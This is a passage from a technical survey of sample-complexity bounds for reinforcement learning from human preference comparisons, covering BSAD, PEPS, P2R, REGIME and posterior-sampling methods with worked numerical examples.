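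PEPS can also run on a fixed budget. The designer divides N episodes evenly among the S states, and 𝓜 updates its choice after every comparison. When the episodes run out, the learner returns whatever actions it has stored. (The printed pseudocode may pair trajectories that start in different states. Each state needs its own pair.)

Garivier and Kaufmann distinguish this fixed-budget setting, where the aim is to minimize the probability of error with a given number of draws, from the fixed-confidence setting, where the aim is to meet a given error limit with as few draws as possible. A fixed budget suits a designer who can collect only a set number of answers, but it doesn't let the designer choose the confidence level of the result.

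*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri and Jain, 2025) bounds the Bayesian simple regret of a method that combines existing comparisons with new exploration. This regret is the final policy's expected shortfall relative to the optimal policy, averaged over the environments that the learner considers possible at the start. A low average doesn't guarantee that the policy is good in the environment at hand.

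Zhang and colleagues compared BSAD with fixed exploration lengths in a small simulation, where adaptive stopping did better.

### When two actions tie

BSAD can stay at one step forever if two optimal actions each win half of their comparisons with each other. But actions of equal value don't always win equally often. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another always gives 1. With error-free single comparisons, the second action wins 90% of the time, and the learner settles on it after about 6ι comparisons. With batches of 16, it wins only 51.5% of the time, and the learner needs about 4,600ι. Larger batches help the learner separate actions of different value, but they make it harder to settle on one of two actions with equal value.

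To handle ties, Zhang and colleagues suggest building the smallest value gap into the algorithm. They don't spell out the rule, but it would work to set a tolerance η and have the learner accept an action once its lower bound is at least 1/2 − η against every rival. The learner then stops comparing tied actions after about ι/η² comparisons. If every inferior action has a preference gap larger than η, the rule still accepts only optimal actions. To choose η, the designer has to know how small the gaps can be.

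The learner's choice between two tied actions can matter with general trajectory rewards, though it doesn't with summed rewards. Suppose the combination lock gives no reward for a correct ending by itself. All the last digits then tie, but only one opens the lock. The correct sequence satisfies BSAD's assumption of a policy that is optimal from every state, but a learner with a tolerance could settle on a wrong last digit and never get any reward. Assuming a unique optimal action at every step rules this out, so for general rewards the uniqueness assumption is more than a simplification.

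Some bandit algorithms handle tied best arms when rewards are visible. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) modifies Track-and-Stop for a known number of best arms. Knowing the number makes the task easier because, if two of five arms are best, the learner can stop once it has ruled out the other three. According to the paper, Degenne and Koolen developed a "sticky" version for an unknown number. To use the known-number approach, BSAD would need to know how many actions tie for best in each state.

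### Confidence in the wrong action

The limit δ on the probability of error applies only if M is large enough to make the optimal action the Condorcet winner. In the jackpot example with D = 10 and error-free answers, the inferior action 2 wins 81% of comparisons at M = 2, and action 1 wins 81% at M = 16. The two records look the same except for which action wins, and in both cases the test stops the comparisons after about 175. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, BSAD settled on a suboptimal policy with M = 2 and M = 4.

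With M = 2, the Condorcet winner is then action 2. Lemma 5 guarantees that the Condorcet winner passes, so BSAD returns the wrong action with probability close to 1. A smaller δ makes this error even more likely. The answers at earlier steps don't reveal the error, because they are correct judgements of trajectories that contain the wrong action.

BSAD keeps M fixed, and no test on the answers at a single batch size can detect the problem, because a different environment in which action 2 is better could produce exactly the same win rates. Repeating some comparisons with larger batches could help reveal it. With error-free answers, the better action's win rate approaches 1 as M grows, so a winner whose lead shrinks may not be the better action. For D = 100, action 2's win rate falls from 98% at M = 2 to 92% at M = 8, 72% at M = 32 and 53% at M = 64, before action 1 takes the lead at M = 69.

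This check can fail too. With D = 10,000, action 2 still wins 99.4% of comparisons at M = 64, and the order doesn't reverse until M is almost 7,000. No batch size rules out a rarer and larger jackpot that would overturn the result.

Choosing a safe M therefore requires outside knowledge of D and the smallest value gap. The general formula 8D²/Δ² is very sensitive to errors in the gap. With D = 1, a designer who believes the smallest gap is 0.1 would use batches of 800, but if the gap is really 0.05, the formula gives 3,200. BSAD adapts the number of comparisons to the answers it receives, but the designer has to set the batch size before the first answer.

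## How many episodes and comparisons are needed

The bound on the number of episodes BSAD needs is the product of two other bounds. Lemma 2 bounds how many times the learner must visit a state before an action passes the stopping test, and Lemma 3 bounds how many episodes those visits take.

### BSAD's bound

Take a state at step h with reach probability p, where the smallest preference gap is Δ̄. Leaving out constants and minor logarithms, the two bounds are

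visits: n = A² · M · log(1/δ) / Δ̄²

episodes: S · A · h² · n / p²

The slowest state determines how long a step takes. Substituting the first bound into the second and adding up the steps gives Theorem 1 in Zhang and colleagues:

K = Σₕ S · A³ · h² · M · log(1/δ) / minₛ,ₐ [Δ̄ₕ(s, a) · pₕ(s)]²

If M is large enough to make the optimal action the Condorcet winner in every state, BSAD stops within K episodes and returns the optimal policy, with a failure probability of order δ. The factors arise as follows:

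- **S and one factor of A** come from exploration, because the learner has to use up the bonuses of all S · A pairs of state and action.
- **A²** comes from the duels, because the number of pairs of actions grows with A².
- **H³** comes from adding up h² over the steps. For five steps the sum is 55, and for many steps it is close to H³/3.
- **M** appears because each comparison takes 2M visits.
- **log(1/δ)** is the price of confidence. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% multiplies it by only 2.5.
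- **1/Δ̄²** is the usual cost of telling a win rate from one half.
- **1/p²** comes from exploration bonuses that shrink like 1/√n. Waiting for a rare state would by itself cost only 1/p.

The theorem uses the smallest product of a state's gap and its reach probability. Suppose one state has a gap of 0.03 and a reach probability of 1, while another at the same step has a gap of 0.3 and a reach probability of 0.1. Both products are 0.03. The summary table in Zhang and colleagues instead uses the product of the smallest gap and the smallest reach probability, which is 0.003 here and gives 100 times as many episodes.

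The bound is linear in S only if the reach probabilities stay the same as S grows. If every episode starts in one of S states chosen uniformly at random, each state has a reach probability of 1/S at the first step, and the bound for that step grows with S³. A learner that waited for each state to appear would need a number of episodes roughly proportional to S.

As an example, a problem might have 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and batches of 16. If the better action wins 81% of comparisons everywhere and the learner can reach any state at will, the bound in Lemma 2 is about 22,400 visits per state. The bound in Lemma 3 is then 22,400 × 20 × 55, or about 25 million episodes, ignoring its unspecified constant. A learner that already knew how to reach each state would need 1.1 million episodes.

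### Value gaps instead of preference gaps

Preference gaps depend on the batch size, so they are awkward to compare with results for visible rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore substitute the batch size from Lemma 1, M = 8D²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest value gap. The best action then wins at least 98% of comparisons, which makes every preference gap at least 0.48, and the bound becomes

K = S · A³ · H³ · D² · log(1/δ) / (Δ² · p²)

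with p as the smallest reach probability. (They print the smallest product of value gap and reach probability here. But the smallest gap sets one batch size for all states, so a state with a large gap needs just as many trajectories per comparison, and the two minima have to be taken separately.)

The factor 1/Δ² now comes from the batch size instead of the number of comparisons. With a preference gap of 0.48, choosing between two actions takes at most about 17ι comparisons, where ι is the logarithmic factor from the stopping rule. This holds whether the value gap is 0.1 or 0.001. But with D = 1, the person sees 1,600 trajectories per comparison when the value gap is 0.1 and 16 million when it is 0.001.

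This conversion also needs error-free answers. Under the logistic link, a large batch wins with probability about 1/2 + Δ/4, so the number of comparisons still grows as 1/Δ². Multiplied by the batch size, the number of episodes grows as 1/Δ⁴. For D = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the squared preference gap contributes a factor of 1,600 instead of about 4, on top of batches of 800. Single comparisons would need far fewer episodes in this case, because the logistic curve is nearly straight when rewards differ by at most 1.

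### Human answers and the best batch size

Theorem 1 counts episodes, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate total for comparisons. Their Lemma 6 leads to one, provided the learner stops asking about a state once an action has passed there:

comparisons ≤ 2 · S · H · A · (A − 1) · ι / Δ̄²

The limit on comparisons does not depend on the reach probability, because a rare state requires more episodes but no more answers. In the example with 10 states, the limit is about 35,000 comparisons, or 8,750 if the records stay close to the true win rates, whereas the drone annotator gave 1,000 answers. The published version of BSAD keeps generating questions about finished states, so its only limit is one question per 2M episodes at a step, or about 770,000 questions in 25 million episodes.

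The batch size affects the number of episodes and the number of answers differently, as the jackpot example with D = 10 shows. Zhang and colleagues do not give the figures below, which follow from the payoffs if answers are error-free and records match the true win rates. Under these assumptions, an action passes after ι/Δ̄² comparisons, each of which takes 2M visits.

| Batch size M | Better action wins | Comparisons | Visits |
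|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 207ι | 3,300ι |
| 16 | 0.81 | 10ι | 320ι |
| 24 | 0.92 | 5.7ι | 270ι |
| 32 | 0.97 | 4.6ι | 295ι |
| 64 | 0.999 | 4.0ι | 510ι |

Batches of 24 trajectories need the fewest visits. In smaller batches the win rate is too close to one half, and in larger ones it has little room left to rise, so the additional trajectories are mostly wasted. Zhang and colleagues also saw the number of visits fall and then rise with batch size in their simulation.

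A batch that is too large is safer than one that is too small. Any size from 20 to 32 takes at most 9% more visits than the minimum, and 64 takes less than twice the minimum. But batches of 7 take about 110 times the minimum, and with smaller batches the learner picks the wrong action. The formula in Lemma 1 gives 1,220 for this example, which is safe but takes 36 times the minimum.

The number of comparisons keeps falling as M grows, but a person comparing two batches of 64 has to watch 128 trajectories per question. A batch larger than 24 makes sense if answers are scarce and trajectories are quick to watch.

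When rewards are not skewed as in the jackpot example, the learner can identify the better action from single comparisons, but batches still reduce the number of questions the person must answer. Suppose the difference in reward between two trajectories follows a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. With single comparisons, the better action wins 54% of the time, and the learner needs about 630ι comparisons and 1,260ι visits. With batches of 100, it wins 84% of the time, and the learner needs 8.6ι comparisons and 1,720ι visits. The person answers about 1/73 as many questions, but the learner needs 36% more visits.

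### Bounds for PPS and PEPS

Xu and colleagues give separate bounds on the number of steps and the number of comparisons. In the table, S is the total number of states over all steps, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator (Corollary 4) | H³SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
| PEPS, preset accuracy (Corollary 6) | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε | H²SA/ε² |
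| PEPS, using every episode (Corollary 8) | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² |
| Lower bound for any method | HSA/ε² | SA/ε² |

The first two results use the dueling bandit algorithm OPT-Maximize, which finds an action within ε₁ of the best after about A/ε₁² comparisons. PPS sets ε₁ in proportion to ε/H, so it needs about H²A/ε² comparisons per state, or H²SA/ε² for all S states. Each comparison uses up to 2H simulator steps.

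The omitted constant includes 1/C₀², where C₀ measures how strongly people's answers respond to differences in value. If C₀ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons.

PEPS has the same bound on comparisons, but it has to run episodes to reach each state. The rarest states it cannot ignore are reached with probability about ε/(2S), so a single visit can take about 2S/ε episodes. This adds the factor of S/ε in the first term of its step bound. The second term covers the steps EULER needs to get started.

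Using every episode saves many steps only when ε is below roughly 1/S, because otherwise start-up dominates the step count. With 50 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and ε = 0.01, it lowers the step bound from about 780 billion to 160 billion but raises the comparison bound from 25 million to 250 million.

### Reward scales and lower bounds

These formulas use different units. Xu and colleagues scale rewards to total at most 1, whereas much of the literature allows up to 1 per step, so up to H in total. With five steps, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of the largest possible total on the first scale and a fiftieth on the second. Zhang and colleagues allow totals up to D. Their summary table also measures PEPS in steps but BSAD in episodes, and omits a factor of A from PEPS's start-up term.

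How close PEPS appears to the optimum depends on the units. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that SAH³/ε² episodes are necessary and sufficient when rewards are visible, up to logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states per step, and rewards can add up to H. In the units of Xu and colleagues, this becomes SA/ε² episodes, or HSA/ε² steps, which is their lower bound.

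Xu and colleagues took that bound from earlier work on visible rewards and stated, without a detailed proof, that it carries over to comparisons. In 2020, their H²SA/ε² comparisons matched the best known number of episodes for learning from rewards, and they cited this match as evidence that PEPS was close to optimal. The result for visible rewards has since improved by a factor of H², but the result for PEPS has not. The gap between them is a factor of 25 with five steps and 400 with 20 steps.

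Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study another kind of limited feedback, in which the learner sees the total reward of an episode but not the states it passed through. Their algorithm also works backwards, choosing the last actions first and exploring at random before them. They prove that regret under this feedback must contain a factor of at least A^(H/2), even with two states per step. For 4 actions and 20 steps, this is about a million. BSAD and PEPS avoid such a factor because they observe the states and can steer towards them.

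Learning from one-bit answers can also require many episodes. Zhuo and colleagues report earlier results for a learner that sees the states and receives one yes-or-no answer for each of m segments of an episode. The probability of "yes" follows a logistic curve in the segment's total reward. The regret of the best known algorithm and the lower bound both grow with exp(H/m), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 20 steps, this factor is about 485 million for one segment and 148 for four. This is probably because the logistic curve is almost flat at high totals, so good and excellent behaviour get nearly the same answers. Comparisons avoid the flat part when the two trajectories have similar rewards, even if both rewards are high.

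### Is learning from comparisons almost no harder?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback is "almost no harder than classic RL", apart from polynomial factors in A and H. They compare BSAD with a 2018 version of Q-learning and with MOCA, an algorithm by Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022) that identifies the best policy from visible rewards. The table leaves out log(1/δ) and minor terms.

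| Method | Feedback | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | Rewards | H³SA/(Δ²p) | Optimal policy |
| Q-learning | Rewards | H⁴SA/ε² | ε-optimal policy |
| BSAD | Error-free batch comparisons | H³SA³D²/(Δ²p²) | Optimal policy |

BSAD has additional factors of A², 1/p and D² compared with MOCA. On MOCA's scale, rewards can add up to H, so D² becomes H². With 10 actions, 5 steps and a reach probability p of 0.1, the three factors multiply to 100 × 10 × 25 = 25,000. The stated exception covers A and H but not p.

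MOCA's single factor of 1/p comes from a strategy in which the learner divides its episodes equally among S · A policies, each the best one for reaching a particular state and taking a particular action there. The learner would then try every action with a frequency of at least p/(SA). *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* gives a finer version of MOCA's bound that uses the best possible mix of policies. It also notes that MOCA's full bound includes further terms that can dominate when δ is very small, so the table makes MOCA look somewhat better than it is.

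BSAD benefits greatly from assuming an idealized person. With visible rewards, the learner has to average on the order of D²/Δ² noisy trajectories to tell two actions apart. In BSAD, the person does this averaging perfectly and reports the result, which the learner requests about 17ι times. The dependence on Δ therefore unsurprisingly matches the dependence with visible rewards. With logistic answers and the same batch size, the dependence would be 1/Δ⁴.

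However, the additional A² and 1/p aren't inherent to comparisons. PPS needs only a single factor of A, and the extra 1/p comes from BSAD's exploration bonuses, which would cause the same loss if rewards were visible. Determining which kind of feedback is harder to learn from requires a lower bound for comparisons, because comparing upper bounds can't show this.

For visible rewards, *Optimal Posterior Sampling* gives such a bound for exact identification. It describes a game in which the learner chooses how to explore and an opponent chooses a false environment with a different optimal policy. The opponent wants the data to look as similar as possible in the true and false environments. If Γ is the most information per episode that the learner can guarantee in telling them apart, any reliable method needs at least

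log(1/(2.4δ)) / Γ

episodes on average. The paper's guarantee of matching this limit holds only as δ approaches zero, so it is less informative for moderate values such as 5%.

None of the works discussed here proves a matching bound for exact identification from comparisons, and it is unclear whether one exists. The same argument applies to a single choice between two actions if the learner uses only win counts. In the jackpot example with M = 16, where the win rate is 81%, it gives a minimum of about 10 comparisons on average for δ = 0.05, while BSAD's stopping rule takes about 120. A full bound would be harder to derive because the learner also sees which states each trajectory passed through. BSAD ignores this information when it counts wins, and a better method might use it.

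### Cheaper goals

A designer may not need the exact optimum. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, look for any policy whose expected reward reaches a threshold μ₀. When such a policy exists, the part of their bound that grows with log(1/δ) is of order H²/(V⋆ − μ₀)², where V⋆ is the best achievable value. This part doesn't depend on S or A, because once the learner has a good candidate, it only has to test that one policy. The number of episodes needed to find the candidate still depends on both.

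Comparisons can show whether a policy beats a reference policy, but not whether it reaches an absolute threshold, since they don't reveal the level of reward. A test against a reference policy would suit one of Li and Cheung's examples, in which a new treatment has to do at least as well as the standard of care.

Earlier comparisons can also reduce the number of new episodes needed. In Agnihotri and Jain, the average shortfall after K new episodes is of order √(q · S² · A · H³ / K), up to logarithmic factors, where q is the probability that a policy based on the earlier comparisons isn't already close to optimal. Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 cuts the number of new episodes needed for the same shortfall by a factor of ten.

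### Regret and tasks without an end

BSAD's regret over T episodes grows only with log T if it sets δ = 1/T and then follows the policy it finds. Exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to log T, and each loses at most D. The policy is wrong with probability of order 1/T, and a wrong policy loses at most D in each of T episodes, so such errors add only a constant multiple of D to the expected regret.

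This guarantee is useful only when T is large. In the example that needed 25 million episodes, the smaller δ more than doubles the logarithm, which raises the bound on exploration alone to nearly 60 million episodes. The guarantee is vacuous for any smaller T.

Logarithmic regret may seem to conflict with Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. They prove that with m raters judging each episode, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(K/m) over K episodes in some environment. But their worst environment can change with K, with actions becoming harder to tell apart as K grows. BSAD's logarithm applies to one fixed environment, and its constant can be huge when the gaps are small. (Shi and colleagues also measure regret by how often a policy beats a reference policy, instead of by reward.)

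Shi and colleagues also consider raters whose preference probabilities differ from the ideal ones by up to ω in total. Regret is then at least of order ω, no matter how many raters there are. If raters are off by a fixed amount in every episode, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero. BSAD's analysis assumes ω is zero.

Some tasks never end, so they have no last step to start from. The usual model discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Zhang and colleagues divide the learner's time into frames of H steps, run BSAD as if each frame were an episode, and use the policy for the first step of a frame at all times. Rewards after the end of a frame are worth at most γ^H/(1 − γ), and a known result limits the total loss from ignoring them to

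2γ^H / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9, keeping this below 0.1 takes frames of 73 steps. For γ = 0.99, it takes 1,215. BSAD's bound grows with the cube of this length, and the result is only ε-optimal. (The printed rule for the person's answers adds up rewards without discounting them, but the proof needs the discount.)

Each frame also starts wherever the last one ended. The bound therefore uses the probability of reaching a state from the worst possible starting point, at every step. On a grid, most cells can't be reached in one move, so this probability is zero and the bound is infinite.

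### Why the bounds say little about language models

In text generation, the state is the whole text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. A bound linear in S is useless at this size, and the A³ factor multiplies it by about 10¹⁴. Identifying the optimal policy exactly also requires finding the best next token after every one of these texts, including the nonsensical ones.

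Reaching a given state is easier with a language model than in most environments, because adding a token to a text always produces the same new text. Only the prompt and the user's later messages are random. A designer can also restart the model from any text, which provides the simulator that PPS needs. But PPS still has to compare actions separately in every state. Treating a whole reply as one action removes the intermediate states, but there are then 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies to compare.

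At this scale, a learner must use answers about one text to guide its choices after others. For visible rewards, Steier surveys bounds that replace S and A with a measure of the problem's structure. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. With 100 features, 20 steps and a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible reward, that is still 160 billion episodes before constants. Steier also warns against applying such bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network, because those features may not satisfy the linearity assumption.

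## Methods that estimate a reward from the comparisons

The backward algorithms keep separate win counts for each state, so answers about one state give no information about another. Most other methods use the answers to estimate the hidden reward, so they can also score trajectories that nobody has compared.

### Fitting a reward and planning with it

The usual model describes each trajectory τ by d numbers, its features φ(τ). For a drone, these might be the distance covered along the circle and the total jerkiness of the commands. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of the features, f(τ) = θ · φ(τ), with unknown weights θ. Given a link function u, the learner chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable, by maximizing

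Σ log u(θ · (φ(winner) − φ(loser)))

over all comparisons. With the logistic link this is ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves quickly. The learner then computes a policy for the fitted reward with any method for visible rewards.

Suppose people prefer a trajectory with features (1, 0) to one with features (0, 0) in 73% of comparisons, and prefer (0, 1) to (0, 0) in 88%. The fitted weights are about 1 and 2. A trajectory with features (3, 1) then has a reward of 5, and one with (0, 2) has a reward of 4, so people should prefer the first 73% of the time, even though nobody has compared that pair.

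A fitted reward also deals with luck without batches, because the learner can estimate an outcome's value and probability separately. In the jackpot example with D = 10, action 1 is better if the jackpot is worth more than 1.9, taking the other payoffs as known. Under the logistic link, people would choose a jackpot of 1.9 over the certain payoff of 1 in 71% of comparisons. They choose the actual jackpot in 99.99%, so the learner soon knows that it is large enough. The learner can measure the jackpot's frequency without asking anyone. This method wouldn't work with error-free answers, because people would choose any jackpot above 1 every time.

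The approach needs two assumptions that the backward algorithms avoid. First, the learner needs the link function, because without it even exact win rates can leave the optimal policy undetermined. An error in the link's scale is harmless because it multiplies every reward by the same factor, but an error in its shape can change which policy looks best. Second, the set of candidate rewards must contain the true one. If rewards add up over steps, a tabular model guarantees this by counting a trajectory's visits to each state-action pair and giving each pair its own weight. But then there are S · A weights to learn, and each comparison is informative only about trajectories that share some state-action pairs with the ones compared.

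### P2R: asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Wang and colleagues connect people to standard reinforcement learning algorithms through an interface called P2R (Preference-to-Reward). The algorithm runs as usual and requests a reward whenever it needs one. P2R handles the requests as follows:

1. Before the first request, put every reward function under consideration into a set 𝓑, and run a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀.
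2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ that already has a label, return that label.
3. Otherwise, check how much the rewards in 𝓑 disagree about f(τ) − f(τ₀). If they differ by less than 2ε₀, return the difference according to any one of them.
4. If they differ by more, have people compare τ with τ₀ m times. Invert the link function to turn the share of wins into a reward difference, and return that.
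5. Remove from 𝓑 every reward whose squared errors on these purchased labels add up to more than β.

Every label is relative to τ₀, so all rewards shift by the same amount and the best policy is unchanged. Most standard algorithms require a reward at every step, so P2R treats a single state and action as a very short trajectory when it is used with them. People then have to judge one action by its immediate reward, without seeing what follows.

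Theorem 4 covers any algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy even when every reward is off by up to g. With P2R, the algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with visible rewards, and people make on the order of

d² / (α²g²)

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest slope of the link over all possible reward differences. The number d is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest list of trajectories in which each reward remains open after all the earlier ones are known. For a weighted sum of features, it is about the number of features.

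The bound doesn't depend on the number of episodes because P2R requests comparisons only for trajectories whose reward is still uncertain, and there can be only about d of these however long the algorithm runs. The second factor of d comes from the number of repetitions, m. The squared errors of about d labels must sum to less than β, which P2R sets to ε₀²/4, so each can be at most about ε₀²/(4d). After m comparisons, the squared error of a win rate is on the order of 1/m, and inverting the link can multiply it by 1/α². P2R therefore needs m of order d/(α²ε₀²).

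Suppose there are 1,000 states, 10 actions and 5 steps with rewards of up to 1 each, and the policy's value may fall short of the optimum by 0.5. For the tabular algorithm that Wang and colleagues use, the bound is about 5 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. If the reward depends on 10 known features, the bound on human comparisons is about 260,000 under the logistic link. If every state-action pair has its own reward, d rises to 10,000 and the bound on comparisons rises to 260 billion. The bound for PPS grows with S · A instead of its square. The guarantees are therefore better for deciding state by state when answers about one state carry no information about others.

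For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues also reduce the dependence on d from cubic to linear by building the preferences into a particular algorithm instead of using an interface. The number of comparisons then also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn. Having people rank K trajectories at a time could reduce the number of questions by up to a factor of K, but the proof assumes that a person ranks several copies of the same pair independently, which Wang and colleagues consider improbable.

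They considered fitting the whole reward before the algorithm starts, but argue that this wastes episodes. Without existing data, finding informative trajectories is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

### REGIME: exploring first and asking once

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, accept this extra exploration so that people can answer all the questions in one session. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four steps:

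1. Explore without any reward until the estimated transition probabilities are accurate under every policy.
2. Use these estimates to choose N pairs of policies, each differing as much as possible in the features that earlier pairs have tested least.
3. Run each pair once and have people compare the N resulting pairs of trajectories.
4. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood, and return the policy with the highest predicted reward.

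For the second step, REGIME keeps a matrix G that starts as a multiple of the identity. It gives each pair of policies the score √(xᵀG⁻¹x), where x is the difference between their expected features, and adds xxᵀ to G when it chooses a pair. Suppose there are two features, G started as the identity, and the 100 pairs chosen so far each differed by 1 in only the first feature. Another such pair scores about 0.1, while a pair that differs by 1 in only the second feature scores 1, so REGIME chooses the latter.

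REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons to find an ε-optimal policy, leaving out factors that depend on the episode length and the sizes of the features and weights. The number of states doesn't appear because REGIME learns the transitions without human feedback. Dueling RL, a 2021 method by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, collects comparisons of new trajectories in every round while learning rewards and transitions together. Zhan and colleagues report that it needs on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² episodes and the same number of comparisons. REGIME needs as many episodes, but only κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

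The factor κ is the inverse of the link's smallest slope. If trajectory rewards lie between 0 and D, the logistic link gives

κ = 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D)

(Zhan and colleagues print 2D in the exponents, which doesn't match their definition.)

| Largest trajectory reward D | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

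The growth is exponential because the logistic curve flattens. The worse of two trajectories wins about one comparison in 22,000 when their rewards differ by 10, and about one in 60,000 when they differ by 11. Telling these rates apart takes a very large number of comparisons.

Large rewards also reduce REGIME's advantage over Dueling RL. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 features, REGIME needs about 190 times fewer answers at D = 1, but only 18% fewer at D = 5, where the κ term dominates both bounds. These figures are for the worst case, in which the trajectories' rewards differ as much as possible.

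In another version of REGIME, people compare two actions in the same state by their value gaps, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues. κ then depends on the largest value gap instead of D. If trajectory rewards reach 10 but no single mistake loses more than 1, κ² falls by a factor of about 19 million. But people would have to know how much they could still gain after each action.

### Posterior sampling

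Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that REGIME's search over pairs of policies is intractable even for tabular MDPs. Dueling Posterior Sampling, by Novoseller and colleagues, replaces the search with random draws. It maintains a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the transitions and rewards given the data so far. In each round, the learner draws two environments from the posterior, computes the best policy for each and runs both policies. A person compares the two trajectories, and the learner updates the posterior.

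While the rewards are uncertain, the two draws tend to differ, so the person has different behaviour to compare. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and exploration decreases without a separate rule to end it.

The learner also has to work out which actions led to the preference. Novoseller and colleagues represent a trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair, and use Bayesian linear regression to predict the comparison results from the differences in these counts. If the preferred trajectory visits a pair three times and the other visits it once, and their counts otherwise match, the pair's estimated reward rises. The regret proof assumes that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its rewards at each step, and that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is linear in the difference between their total rewards. The proof also has to account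 for both policies adding to the regret when only the difference between their trajectories is informative, a difficulty that doesn't arise when rewards are visible.

Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) adapts this scheme to finding a good final policy. Agnihotri and Jain presented it with Deepak Ramachandran and Zheng Wen at AISTATS in May 2026. PSPL starts with N existing comparisons by an imperfect rater, collects one new comparison in each of K episodes, and then returns the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

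Two numbers describe the rater. The first, β, measures how decisively the rater answers. A rater who perceives a reward difference of 0.5 between two trajectories picks the one they think is better 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 10. The second, λ, measures how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater's weight on each feature differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. If two trajectories have a true reward difference of 0.5 and their features differ by a vector of length 1, a rater with λ = 1 has a 31% chance of believing the worse one is better. Asking the same rater again doesn't correct this error, because their weights stay the same.

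In full, the bound in Agnihotri and Jain on the final policy's average shortfall, which holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, is

√( 20 · q · S²AH³ · ln(2KSA/δ₁) / [2K(1 + L) − L] ), with L = ln(SAH/δ₁)

where q again bounds the chance that the old comparisons don't already yield a nearly optimal policy. Take 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and δ₁ = 0.05, and aim for a shortfall of 0.5 out of a possible 5. With q = 1, the bound calls for about 2.5 million new comparisons, and with q = 0.01 about 19,000.

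The formula for q is harder to accept. If γ bounds the rater's chance of preferring the worse trajectory, it is

q = 2·exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4)

With 100 old comparisons and γ = 0.25, q is below 0.00003 whether there are ten states or a million. A hundred comparisons can't cover a million states, so the result can hold only if the old data cover the states that matter, and the formula includes no measure of that coverage.

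Exact draws from PSPL's posterior are hard to compute. The practical version leaves out a random quarter of the new answers and 40% of the old ones, adds noise to the prior, refits the model and uses the result as a draw.

### Random exploration with selected questions

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood and then, without computing a full posterior, draw new weights at random from a normal distribution that is wider in directions the data have tested less. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy for the drawn weights, and a person compares one of its trajectories with one from the previous policy. They centre the distribution on the fitted weights to keep regret low, or on zero to find a good final policy. Centring it on zero keeps exploration from favouring behaviour that already looks good.

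This second version needs on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons, versus κ²d²/ε² for REGIME. At κ = 150, its bound is 15 times smaller than REGIME's with 10 features, but REGIME's is smaller with more than 150 features. The comparison is rough because the two papers define κ over different ranges. The method assumes a logistic link and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It restricts the transitions only by requiring an algorithm that can solve the environment for any given reward, and that algorithm has to run again in every round.

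People also have to answer in every round. A refined version avoids this by collecting pairs of trajectories without asking about them until their information, measured by the determinant of a matrix like REGIME's G, has grown by a set factor. It then selects the most informative pairs, some of them more than once, and stops selecting when they provide as much information as asking about every collected pair would. People can answer the selected questions in parallel. With 10 features, trajectory feature vectors of length at most 1 and a question session each time the determinant doubles, 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 sessions.

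The selection doesn't reduce the number of answers in the worst case. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, earlier work proved that regret of order √T over T rounds can require on the order of T answers. Any savings depend on the environment producing many redundant pairs.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of known features. The designer supplies a class of possible rewards and a class of possible value functions. Both must contain a close approximation to the true function, and a helper class must contain approximately every result of a Bellman update. With total rewards scaled to at most 1, the number of comparisons is on the order of

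C · H³ · log(N) / ε²

where N measures the size of the classes and C is the coverability. This is the largest factor by which any policy visits a state and action more often than one well-chosen fixed distribution does. It is at most S · A in a table, but it can remain small with infinitely many states. The bound leaves out a factor for the sensitivity of people's answers.

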